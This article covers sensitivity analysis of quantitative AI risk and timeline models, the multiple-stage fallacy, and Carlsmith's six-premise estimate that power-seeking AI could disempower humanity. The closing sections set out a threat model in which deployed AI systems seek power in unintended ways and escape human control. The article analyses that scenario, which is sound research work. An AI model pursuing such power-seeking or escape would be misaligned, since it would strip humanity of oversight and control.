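# Sensitivity analysis of quantitative AI risk and takeoff models

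## What sensitivity analysis measures, and the two kinds of model it is applied to

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result depends on each of its inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which ideally comes first. An uncertainty analysis gives the spread of results a model produces when its inputs vary across their plausible values. A sensitivity analysis divides that spread among the inputs, so that a modeller can say, for example, that one input alone accounts for 70% of it. Many modellers confuse the two, and economists often use "sensitivity analysis" to mean a check on how wide the spread is.

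The inputs to AI forecasting models are mostly judgements or extrapolations from a few years of data. The events these models forecast have not happened, so nobody can score the models against past cases. A reader can still check whether changing a doubtful input leaves a model's output roughly the same or shifts it by a factor of ten.

### Risk figures and dates

Some of these models end in a risk figure. The modeller breaks a catastrophe into stages, gives each stage a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies:

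P(catastrophe) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". An estimate built this way is called a probability decomposition, and the best known in the field is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's, which has six premises. The product is the chance that all the stages happen, by a theorem of probability. It equals the chance of the catastrophe only if every route to the catastrophe goes through all the stages.

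Other models output a date or a duration. They simulate AI development over time. Spending buys hardware and researchers improve algorithms, which together make AI systems more capable. In many of these models, the AI systems then take over part of the research and speed it up. Estimates of when AI will reach a stated capability are called timelines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives its timelines partly as a median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a stated partial capability to a far higher one, and takeoff models estimate its length.

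Two quantities turn up in nearly all of the date models. Compute is the number of floating point operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications, that a program carries out as it runs; that is the definition in AI 2027, a forecast scenario. Effective compute is the physical compute that goes into training a system, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles its hardware and also finds a training method that needs a third as many operations for the same performance, its effective compute has gone up sixfold. (Usage varies a little. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same multiplication to the compute that runs AI systems after training.)

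The other quantity is the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR measures. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. A system with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour, though it may need far less than an hour to do them.

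### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest method, one-at-a-time analysis, the modeller sets one input to the bottom and then the top of its range, keeps the others at their central values, and records how the result changes. The modeller repeats this for each input. Modellers often show the results as a tornado chart, a stack of horizontal bars, one for each input, with the widest at the top.

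A closely related measure is elasticity, the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in an input. For a result *Y* and an input *x* it is

elasticity = (∂*Y*/∂*x*) × (*x*/*Y*)

Multiplying by *x*/*Y* removes the units, so a modeller can compare an input in dollars with an input in years. If the elasticity is 1, a 1% increase in the input raises the result by about 1%, while an elasticity of 0.1 means a rise of only about 0.1%.

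In a product of probabilities, every factor has an elasticity of exactly 1, so elasticity does not distinguish between them. Suppose the chance that a dangerous system is built is 0.5, and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe is 0.1. The product is 0.05. Raising either factor by 10% raises the product by 10%, to 0.055.

Suppose that the evidence on the 0.5 is fairly good, with plausible values from 0.4 to 0.6, while the 0.1 is close to a guess and could be anything from 0.01 to 0.5. Varying the 0.5 across its range moves the product from 0.04 to 0.06, while varying the 0.1 moves it from 0.005 to 0.25. An input's importance depends both on how strongly the model responds to it and on how uncertain the input is. When the uncertainties are small, an input's contribution to the standard deviation of the result is about |∂*Y*/∂*x*| times the input's standard deviation.

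A tornado chart that varies every input by plus or minus 10% can therefore mislead. For the two-stage chain, it would show two bars of equal length, although bars based on the real ranges would differ by a factor of twelve. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, tells cost estimators that varying inputs by a subjective percentage is not a valid sensitivity analysis, and that they should document where each range comes from.

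The same problem arises in models that forecast dates, where it can be harder to see. In an invented example, effective compute must grow 1,000-fold before AI reaches some capability, and it grows tenfold a year, so the wait is three years. If the required growth is 10% larger, the wait lengthens by about fifteen days, an elasticity of roughly 0.14. That low elasticity understates how much the required growth matters, because researchers do not know it to within 10% and may not know it to within a factor of a thousand. If it is a million-fold instead of 1,000-fold, the wait doubles to six years.

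Giving each input a range that reflects its actual uncertainty fixes one fault of one-at-a-time analysis, but the method still never moves two inputs together. In the two-stage chain, raising the better-known factor from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.01 to the product if the other factor is 0.1, and 0.05 if it is 0.5. Inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another, as it does here. One-at-a-time analysis gave a span of 0.005 to 0.25 for the product, but the full span runs from 0.004, with both factors at their lowest, to 0.30, with both at their highest.

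With two inputs this omission is modest, but it grows quickly as inputs are added. Saltelli and colleagues give a geometric argument that goes back to the 2010 paper *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. Each combination of input values can be treated as a point in a cube with one dimension for each input. Points that differ from the centre in only one coordinate all lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half of the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25% of it in ten. One-at-a-time analysis explores only a cross of lines within the ball, so it never tests the corners of the cube, where several inputs are extreme at once. Many corners are improbable if the inputs are independent, but the argument still shows that the method gives no information about them. The omission is harmless only for a linear model, where an input has the same effect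 everywhere.

Changing one input at a time in a nonlinear model is nevertheless common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that 57 did this in a model that was plainly nonlinear. In another 125, they could not determine either the method or whether the model was linear.

### Moving all the inputs together

Monte Carlo simulation varies all of a model's inputs at once, so the results reflect interactions between them. The modeller replaces each input's single value with a probability distribution, draws a value from each distribution, runs the model, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution with a median, an interval that contains 95% of them, and perhaps a long tail.

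This is still an uncertainty analysis: it gives the spread without dividing it up. The usual way to divide it is by variance, and the standard measures are Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Write *Y* for the result and *x*ᵢ for one input. The first-order index is

*S*ᵢ = Var( E[*Y* | *x*ᵢ] ) / Var(*Y*)

The numerator measures how much the average result varies with *x*ᵢ. Suppose all the runs are sorted by *x*ᵢ and cut into narrow bins. The index is high when the average result rises or falls steeply from bin to bin, which means *x*ᵢ has a strong effect of its own, and near zero when the averages are all alike. It equals the expected share of the variance that would vanish if only the exact value of *x*ᵢ became known. The index can therefore help decide which input to measure next, and Tadepalli uses it this way for an intelligence explosion.

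A low first-order index does not make an input harmless. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, show a standard test function in which one input has a first-order index of about zero and still shapes the result, entirely through its interaction with another. The total index catches this:

*T*ᵢ = E[ Var(*Y* | all inputs except *x*ᵢ) ] / Var(*Y*)

The total index of an input *x*ᵢ is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if every other input were known. It counts the input's own effect, *S*ᵢ, plus all its interactions with other inputs, so it can never be smaller than *S*ᵢ. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) explains that subtracting *S*ᵢ from the total index gives the part of the input's influence that comes from interactions. A modeller can safely fix an input at one value only when its total index is close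 to zero.

The two-stage chain is simple enough to do without a computer. Let each factor be equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the other. For a product of independent factors *p* and *q*, with means *m* and variances *v*, the variance is

Var(*pq*) = *m*ₚ²*v*_q + *m*_q²*v*ₚ + *v*ₚ*v*_q

The three terms are the effect of *q* alone, the effect of *p* alone, and their interaction. When *p* ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and *q* from 0.01 to 0.5, they account for about 95%, 4% and 1% of the total, respectively. The two inputs therefore differ more than twentyfold in how much of the uncertainty they explain, even though their elasticities are identical. If both ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, each would explain 43% on its own and their interaction would explain 13%, which first-order indices alone would not show.

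The shape of the distributions also matters. Drawing *q* uniformly between 0.01 and 0.5 gives an average of 0.255, far above the central guess of 0.1, and raises the mean of the product from 0.05 to about 0.13. If the draws are instead spread evenly over orders of magnitude within the same limits, the mean of the product is about 0.06. The choice of distribution is therefore an assumption that can double the answer, and a table of indices will not show its effect.

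According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), Sobol indices also require that the inputs be independent of one another and that the result be a single number. It adds that the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of inputs plus two, so six inputs and a thousand sample points require 8,000 runs. That is a lot of computation for a climate model but very little for a formula. The independence requirement is more of a problem, because a person who was too optimistic about one stage of a catastrophe was probably too optimistic about others. If the errors are correlated, extreme products are more likely than independent draws suggest.

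Puy and colleagues note that variance can be a poor measure of uncertainty when results are heavily skewed or fall into separate clusters. Arrival dates are prone to both problems, since some runs of a model may give an arrival within five years and others no arrival at all. When some runs give no arrival, the variance has no finite value. One remedy is to analyse a yes-or-no result, such as whether arrival occurs before a given year.

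### Doubt about the model itself

Everything so far concerns parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values that go into a model, rather than structural uncertainty, which is doubt about its equations or stages. *Learning Discrepancy Models From Experimental Data* (2019), a paper on modelling physical systems, makes the same distinction. It says that a parameter may be inaccurate or, worse, the model may lack an important term or contain one that does not belong. A cause of catastrophe missing from a probability decomposition is a structural error. In a model of AI progress, the error may be in the shape of a growth curve.

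Modellers can test a model's structure by building the model in more than one form, giving each version the same inputs as far as possible, and comparing the results. In the invented case of the 1,000-fold gap, with steady tenfold growth each year, widening the gap from a thousand to a million added three years. If progress instead feeds on itself, so that the first factor of ten takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the 1,000-fold gap closes in 1.75 years and the millionfold gap in 1.97. Widening the gap then adds only about eighty days, and the input to worry about becomes the rate at which growth speeds up, which the steady-growth version does not contain.

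Statisticians who work with complex models sometimes add a discrepancy term, an explicit allowance for the gap between model and reality. Without one, according to *Bayesian uncertainty analysis for complex systems biology models* (2016), every result assumes that the model represents reality perfectly for some value of its inputs. Biologists can estimate the size of the discrepancy from experiments. Forecasters have nothing to estimate it from for a takeoff that has not happened, so they can only compare the model structures that somebody has thought to write down. Saltelli and colleagues point out that teams starting from the same data may well write down different ones.

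The share of Monte Carlo runs that end in some event depends on the chosen input distributions, so it is not the probability of that event. Tadepalli makes this point about the runs that end in a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with the stock of hardware held fixed. Tadepalli chose the input distributions for those runs to span the published evidence. The model also has no term for the compute that researchers use to run experiments, which Tadepalli counts among the biggest potential bottlenecks. Even if a shortage of this compute would halt the acceleration, no such shortage could appear in any of the 200,000 draws, and experimental compute has no sensitivity index.

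## The multiple-stage fallacy: the charge against multiplied probabilities

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people who multiply the probabilities of many stages tend to get an answer that is too low. He called this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy and took his main example from an American election. Nate Soares later made the same criticism of Carlsmith's six premises.

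In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, outlined "six stages of doom" for Donald Trump's bid for the Republican presidential nomination, as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* recounts. That month Silver gave Trump, who went on to win the nomination, a 2% chance. According to Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016), Silver had raised his estimate only to 12 or 13% by late January 2016, just before voting began.

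Six stages whose probabilities multiply to 2% have a geometric mean of about 52%. If the mean is 70% instead, the product is 12%. A critic could therefore think each stage's probability is only somewhat too low and still reach an answer six times as high.

One upset is weak evidence against a method. Trump's win favours a forecast of 12% over a forecast of 2% by six to one, but a forecaster who said 12% also expected him to lose. In May 2016 Silver judged that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate", as quoted in MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016). He also admitted that he had not built a real statistical model, and Sam Wang agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016). It is hard to say how much of the error came from splitting the forecast into stages and how much from Silver's low opinion of Trump.

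Yudkowsky's second example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death will one day be revived. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman quotes the charge at length and answers it point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

### Why multiplication itself is not the error

The rule for multiplying stages, which probability textbooks call the chain rule, follows from the definition of a conditional probability:

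P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

For three stages, put the definition in place of each conditional term:

P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)] = P(A and B and C)

Everything on the left cancels except the last numerator. The two sides are equal whether or not the events depend on one another, as long as no denominator is zero. A longer chain adds more fractions, which cancel in the same way. If a product comes out wrong, either some of the stage probabilities are wrong or the list of stages does not match the event.

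Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that this equation is false. He thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares identified a real problem, but that many readers adopted the name without following the argument. He says the real mistakes are treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly on earlier stages.

### Conditioning on the earlier stages

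Yudkowsky's first point is that someone estimating the probability of a late stage has to condition on every earlier stage having already happened. He suspected that Silver had kept his original view of Trump when estimating whether Trump would collect delegates from March to June, even though Trump would have been a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed if he had survived until March.

An example from online discussion of the fallacy shows how large this error can get. A jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally likely. The probability of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is 1/3, because the first bean is blue with probability 1/3 and, if it is, each of the other 99 is blue with probability 1. Using 1/3 for all 100 draws instead gives (1/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁸.

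Evidence about a candidate is less decisive than a bean from that jar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate must survive six stages. There is a 90% chance that he is an ordinary protest candidate, who survives each stage with probability 0.4, and a 10% chance that he has durable support and survives each with probability 0.95. Before the race starts, his chance of surviving any given stage is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.455. By Bayes' rule, each stage he survives makes durable support more likely, which raises the probability that he survives the next one. The table compares the correct conditional probabilities with those of a forecaster who never updates and those of one who makes only half the needed adjustment at every stage.

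| Stage | No updating | Half the needed update | Correct conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Product | 0.9% | 3.0% | 7.7% |

The middle column shows a subtler version of the charge. Yudkowsky argued that even people who know they should condition each stage on the earlier ones do not update far enough, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their estimates less than watching him win them. In the invented case, a forecaster who updates halfway still gets less than half the correct probability.

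Kaufman accepts this as a real downside of the method and a reason to take its predictions less seriously. He denies that he ignored conditioning, though, and a footnote in his original post, *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, supports him. There he says that each failure probability assumes that none of the failures listed above it has occurred. For instance, his figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business is the probability that it does so given that society has not collapsed. He also says that he gave a low probability to a computer simulation of him costing too much to run, because a world able to run one would probably have very cheap computing.

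Conditioning on earlier stages can also lower the later probabilities. Byrnes gives the example of an AI development team that notices and fixes three problems in a row. That team is less likely to prevent a fourth problem before it arises, since it has shown only that it can fix problems after they occur. A team that has prevented every problem so far deserves more confidence about the next one. A forecaster who fails to condition may therefore give an estimate that is too low or too high, depending on what the earlier stages would reveal.

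### Stages that other routes can bypass

A chain may also include a stage that the outcome does not need. Suppose a stage has a 0.3 chance of happening, and if it fails, there is still a 0.5 chance of reaching the next stage another way. The chance of reaching the next stage is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A forecaster who multiplies by 0.3 instead cuts the final probability by more than half, even though 0.3 is a good estimate for the stage as described.

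Yudkowsky did not think that this had played a critical role in Silver's forecast, but he said he had often seen it elsewhere, and he accused Kaufman of it too. Kaufman replied that the only serious path he could see from signing up to being revived was for someone to scan the preserved brain and run it as a simulation. He put physical revival below 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect the tissue from ice are so toxic, and he thought the more exotic suggestions were less likely still. If he is right about those routes, leaving them out hardly changes his estimate. Whether he is right is a question about cryonics, which a rule about multiplying probabilities cannot settle.

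If a modeller finds a route to the outcome that bypasses a stage, they can redefine the stage broadly enough to include every such route. Alternatively, they can calculate a separate chain of probabilities for each route and add the results, taking care not to count any scenario twice.

### Reluctance to give numbers near 1

Yudkowsky's remaining point is that people tend to pick middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can drive the product towards zero, even if readers supply the numbers themselves. He added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

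The effect grows with the number of stages. A forecaster who never assigns a stage more than 0.8 cannot give a five-stage event more than 33% or a ten-stage event more than 11%, however strong the evidence is. Later estimates of AI risk use chains of both lengths. When all the factors share an error, the product's elasticity with respect to that error equals the number of stages, compared with 1 for an error in a single factor. If caution makes every stage 10% too low, the product is 47% too low with six stages and 65% too low with ten.

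Modellers can avoid the multiple-stage fallacy by giving each stage a higher probability as they divide the argument more finely. If a stage has probability 0.8 and a modeller splits it into four, the four parts have to average about 0.95 to give the same product. A person who gives 0.8 to each part has lowered the stage's probability to 0.41 without learning anything about it. Modellers can check for this error by asking some people about the whole stage and others about its parts, then comparing the answers. A large gap shows that the number of stages is affecting the result, but not which answer is more accurate.

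Kaufman concedes that his first attempt had this fault. He had asked about so many kinds of "other" failure that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for "other reasons". He says he corrected this in the follow-up, where Yudkowsky still accused him of a trick. Kaufman also says he wanted cryonics to work, fixed in advance the probability at which he would sign up, and would have signed up if the model had come out the other way. That answers the charge of motivated scepticism, but someone without that motive can still give middling probabilities.

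### The same error in the other direction

A long list can also make an event look too likely. If several routes lead to an outcome and no two of them can happen together, the probability of the outcome is the sum of theirs. Twenty such routes, each with a true probability of 1%, give a total of 20%. Someone who finds 1% uncomfortably extreme and says 3% for each gets 60%. Independent routes can produce a similar error. A person who refuses to go below 1% for any of a hundred independent routes must give the outcome a probability of at least 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

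People seldom write this sum out. More often they just call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that the outcome could happen in many ways, and leave the listener with the impression of a high total. Such an argument can be sound, and it overstates the probability only if the speaker or listener overrates the individual routes or counts overlapping ones twice.

In an earlier exchange over Kaufman's cryonics figures, Yudkowsky said he could make success sound almost certain by lumping the failures into one or two categories and splitting the paths to success ever more finely. He said he didn't because it would be dishonest. Forecasters can break down either an event or its opposite, and the choice affects whether a reluctance to use extreme probabilities pushes the estimate up or down.

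Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe can also multiply probabilities. In one such argument, two dozen things change between the AI systems that people can still correct and the more powerful ones that they cannot, and safety measures must survive every change on the first try. If they have a 95% chance of surviving each change, independently of the others, they have only a 29% chance of surviving all 24. For a 90% chance overall, they would need about a 99.6% chance at each change, and few people would assign a probability that high to a prediction about AI. The argument multiplies probabilities to reach a low chance of safety, so the multiple-stage charge applies to it just as it does to arguments that multiply probabilities to reach a low chance of catastrophe.

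The answer depends on whether the successes are correlated. Developers of image-generating AI solved the problems of hands, birds, colour and composition, partly because learning one of these things is not independent of learning the others. A sceptic who treated them as separate problems could have concluded that nobody would solve them all. Defenders of the argument for catastrophe reply that these developers had many attempts, and that a badly drawn hand did no serious harm. Both points concern the conditional probabilities, which depend on how strongly success on one problem predicts success on the next and how many attempts each problem allows.

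### Experiments on judging compound events

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a compound event directly, or estimate the probability of each stage and multiply them. Psychologists have found large errors in people's judgements of compound events, but most of the experiments are relevant to only one of these methods.

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel had people choose between two gambles, one that paid out on a single event and one that paid out on a compound event made up of a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged the compound event's probability to be too close to that of its components. They overestimated the probability of conjunctions, where every event in the series must happen, and underestimated the probability of disjunctions, where at least one must happen.

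For example, suppose someone draws a marble seven times from a bag in which 90% are red, putting it back each time. The chance that all seven draws are red is 0.9⁷, or 48%. If only 10% of the marbles are red, the chance of at least one red draw in seven is 52%.

People who judge a chain as a whole overestimate its probability, and multiplying corrects them when the stage probabilities are known, as the 90% is for the marbles. In a forecast, each stage probability is itself a judgement, and Yudkowsky argues that those judgements are too low. People can therefore overestimate a conjunction when they judge it as a whole, yet underestimate it when they multiply their estimates for each stage.

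*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how an incomplete list of causes affects people's estimates. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. One group of experienced mechanics saw a tree of reasons a car might not start, with seven main branches that included the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They estimated how many of 100 hypothetical cars that would not start belonged to each branch. A second group saw the same tree without three of those branches. The cases from the missing branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew by only half as much as it should have. Non-mechanics neglected the missing branches even more.

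This result applies more to the choice of stages than to the probabilities assigned to them. Readers probably won't fully allow for what a modeller leaves out, so the estimate will be too high if the omission is a way for the chain to break, and too low if it is another route to the outcome. Adding a line for "anything else" helps only partly, since the mechanics had such a line and underused it.

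Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that splitting a category into its parts raises its judged probability, an effect they call unpacking. People give a higher figure for death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than for death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. To test whether people were taking the longer description as a hint that the event is likely, the researchers asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A random digit gives no such hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

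Their theory attaches a probability to a description rather than to an event. Each description *A* has a support *s*(*A*), the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and people judge *A* against an alternative *B* as

P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

A broad description such as "something else" usually gets less support than the possibilities within it get in total. Suppose four possibilities have equal support, and lumping any three together as "something else" halves their combined support. Each possibility, when judged against the other three lumped together, then gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four probabilities add up to 160%.

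Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, looked for this excess in 115 students and staff at Stanford. Participants were told which course a college student had taken and that the student majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. They gave the probability of each major on separate questions. The four answers should add up to 100%, but only 7 participants had totals at or below that. Totals were higher for courses that fitted all four majors well, such as statistics, than for courses like modern physics. Koehler and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which physicians and options traders made the same kind of error, so expertise does not remove it.

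Kaufman's cryonics estimate was a list of ways to fail. The theory of unpacking predicts that a longer list will raise people's total for failure and so lower their estimate of success, which was Yudkowsky's objection to it. The theory equally predicts that unpacking the ways to succeed would raise the estimate. It implies that the two formats will produce different estimates, but not which is more accurate, and people who see only "cryonics works" may still forget most of what could go wrong.

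Attaching a number to each part can reverse the effect. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 390 online participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some participants also read the names of seven fleas that could carry it. Others read the names with each flea's probability, such as 8%, which together added up to 58%. Across the experiments, an outcome seemed less likely when people saw the low probabilities of its separate causes, even though they had also seen the total. Karmarkar and Kupor think that people combine the small numbers in a way closer to averaging than to adding. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, had already proposed averaging to explain why people often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone.

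The fleas are alternative causes rather than successive stages, so the experiment does not test a chain like Silver's. But it does concern people who read a risk estimate rather than make one. A reader who sees a total beside a column of small numbers may think the risk is lower than the total shows, even if the modeller has made no mistake.

None of these experiments compared the accuracy of staged and direct estimates of a real future event. Kaufman's evidence that staging helps comes from business. Companies commonly predict how many people will complete a purchase or sign-up by estimating the share who get through each step and multiplying. He says the results are imperfect but much better than guesses at the overall rate, though he gives no figures. He also argues that thinking through the steps counters the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's plans to go more smoothly than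 they do.

A company can watch thousands of customers go through each step, so it can measure conditional probabilities such as the share who pay among those who filled in a form. Silver had no such record for a candidate like Trump, and had to imagine the later stages from the summer before the vote. Kaufman thought two failed examples were too few to judge the method by, and asked his readers for others, successful or not. A proper comparison would need forecasters to make both kinds of estimate for the same events, with enough known outcomes to show whether forecasts of 2% or 12% were more accurate.

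## Carlsmith's six premises and the disagreement among his reviewers, 2021 to 2023

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated a 5% chance that AI systems will escape human control, seize power and ruin humanity's future by 2070. He wrote the report for his employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which then asked outsiders to review it and assign their own probabilities to each of his premises. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

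Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems he calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they represent fairly accurately what they could gain by holding power over people. The last column of the table shows how the total changes if one premise becomes certain and the other five keep their values.

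| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
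| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.4% |

Each credence is conditional on every premise above it being true. For example, the 65% for high-impact failures applies only if people can build APS systems, want to, and find safe ones much harder to make. The chance that the first four premises all hold is 13.5%, and multiplying by the last two credences reduces it to 5.1%.

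Carlsmith's doubt about incentives comes mostly from the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do the work instead. On alignment difficulty, he expects it to be very hard to make a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. Making one that behaves well in the circumstances it will meet may be much easier, and he expects testing to catch many of the bad ones before deployment. On disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the loss of all human control, and that governments and companies would have a chance to respond in between.

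### Varying the premises

The six premises have equal elasticity because the total is their product, but they differ in how far they can rise. Certainty about either of the 40% premises would raise the total to just under 13%, and certainty about both would raise it to 32%. The catastrophe premise is already so close to 1 that certainty about it would add only about a quarter of a percentage point, but it still matters because it could fall a long way.

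Moderate changes to the premises compound quickly when they all go in the same direction. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, although none of those probabilities seems extreme. Carlsmith put low-end and high-end values into all six premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. The geometric mean of the premises is about 46% at the low end, 61% in his central estimate and 86% at the high end.

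He adds that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he is focusing on. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and says the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. He also worries that most of the people he discusses the subject with already take the risk seriously. He treats the product as a lower bound because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even when the incentives are weak. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

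In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Modest increases in several premises are enough to double the total. If each of the first five rises by about a seventh, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 74%, the product reaches 10%. Raising disempowerment alone from 40% to 78% has the same effect. The new total is compatible with both, although they are very different changes of opinion.

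### Where the reviewers disagree

Twelve reviewers let Carlsmith publish their answers. Several were philosophers, and others worked on AI safety or forecasting. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, later co-wrote AI 2027. The table gives the reviewers' credences and the totals they reported, in per cent. Only some of them got their total by multiplying their credences.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Reported total |
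|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | >77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
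| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous academic | >99 | 50 | none | >80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | <0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Soares's total comes from a version with three premises. He chose the six figures in his row "off the cuff" in his written comments, and they multiply to 69%.

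The median total is about 3%, so Carlsmith's 5% is near the middle. To find which premises drive the disagreement, it helps to take logarithms, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs:

log *P* = log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*₆

The variance of log *P* across reviewers then divides exactly among the six premises. The share belonging to premise *i* is

share*ᵢ* = Cov(log *p*ᵢ, log *P*) / Var(log *P*)

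This share counts the spread of answers on the premise, plus the covariance of those answers with the answers on every other premise. A premise gets a large share if reviewers differ widely on it, and a larger one if the reviewers who give it a low number also give low numbers to the other premises. Ten reviewers supplied all six figures. Thorstad's total is so far below the rest that the calculation is worth doing with and without him.

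| Premise | Share, ten reviewers | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1% | 19% |
| Incentives | 9% | 4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 46% | 24% |
| High-impact failures | 7% | 18% |
| Disempowerment | 36% | 24% |
| Catastrophe | under 1% | 10% |

With all ten reviewers included, the premises on alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for more than four-fifths of the spread. Most of that is due to one reviewer, who gave alignment difficulty 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%. Without him, these two premises still contribute the most, but they account for just under half of the spread, and timelines and high-impact failures are not far behind.

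Thorstad's figures reflect a settled view. He wanted a better argument that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power, and he doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. His later paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, set out five challenges to the mathematical results that other researchers had offered in support of the power-seeking claim. Still, the claim that alignment difficulty and disempowerment explain most of the disagreement depends heavily on this one reviewer.

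It also depends on using a log scale, where the gap between 0.00002% and 0.4% is nearly twice as large as the gap between 0.4% and 69%. Many readers would care more about the second gap, since it separates a small risk from a likely disaster.

The reviewers' probabilities for individual premises are also harder to compare than they look. The *Alignment report reviewer questions*, sent with the draft, asked for rough probabilities on imprecise claims and only "a loose sense" of where each reviewer stood. The anonymous engineer gave 10% to high-impact failures and then 90% to disempowerment, while Levinstein gave 80% and 50%. They may disagree about what will happen, but they may also have drawn the line between a damaging failure and an unrecoverable one in different places, which would shift probability from one premise to the next without changing the product. Carlsmith thinks the overall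 probability of permanent disempowerment is less ambiguous than the premises leading up to it.

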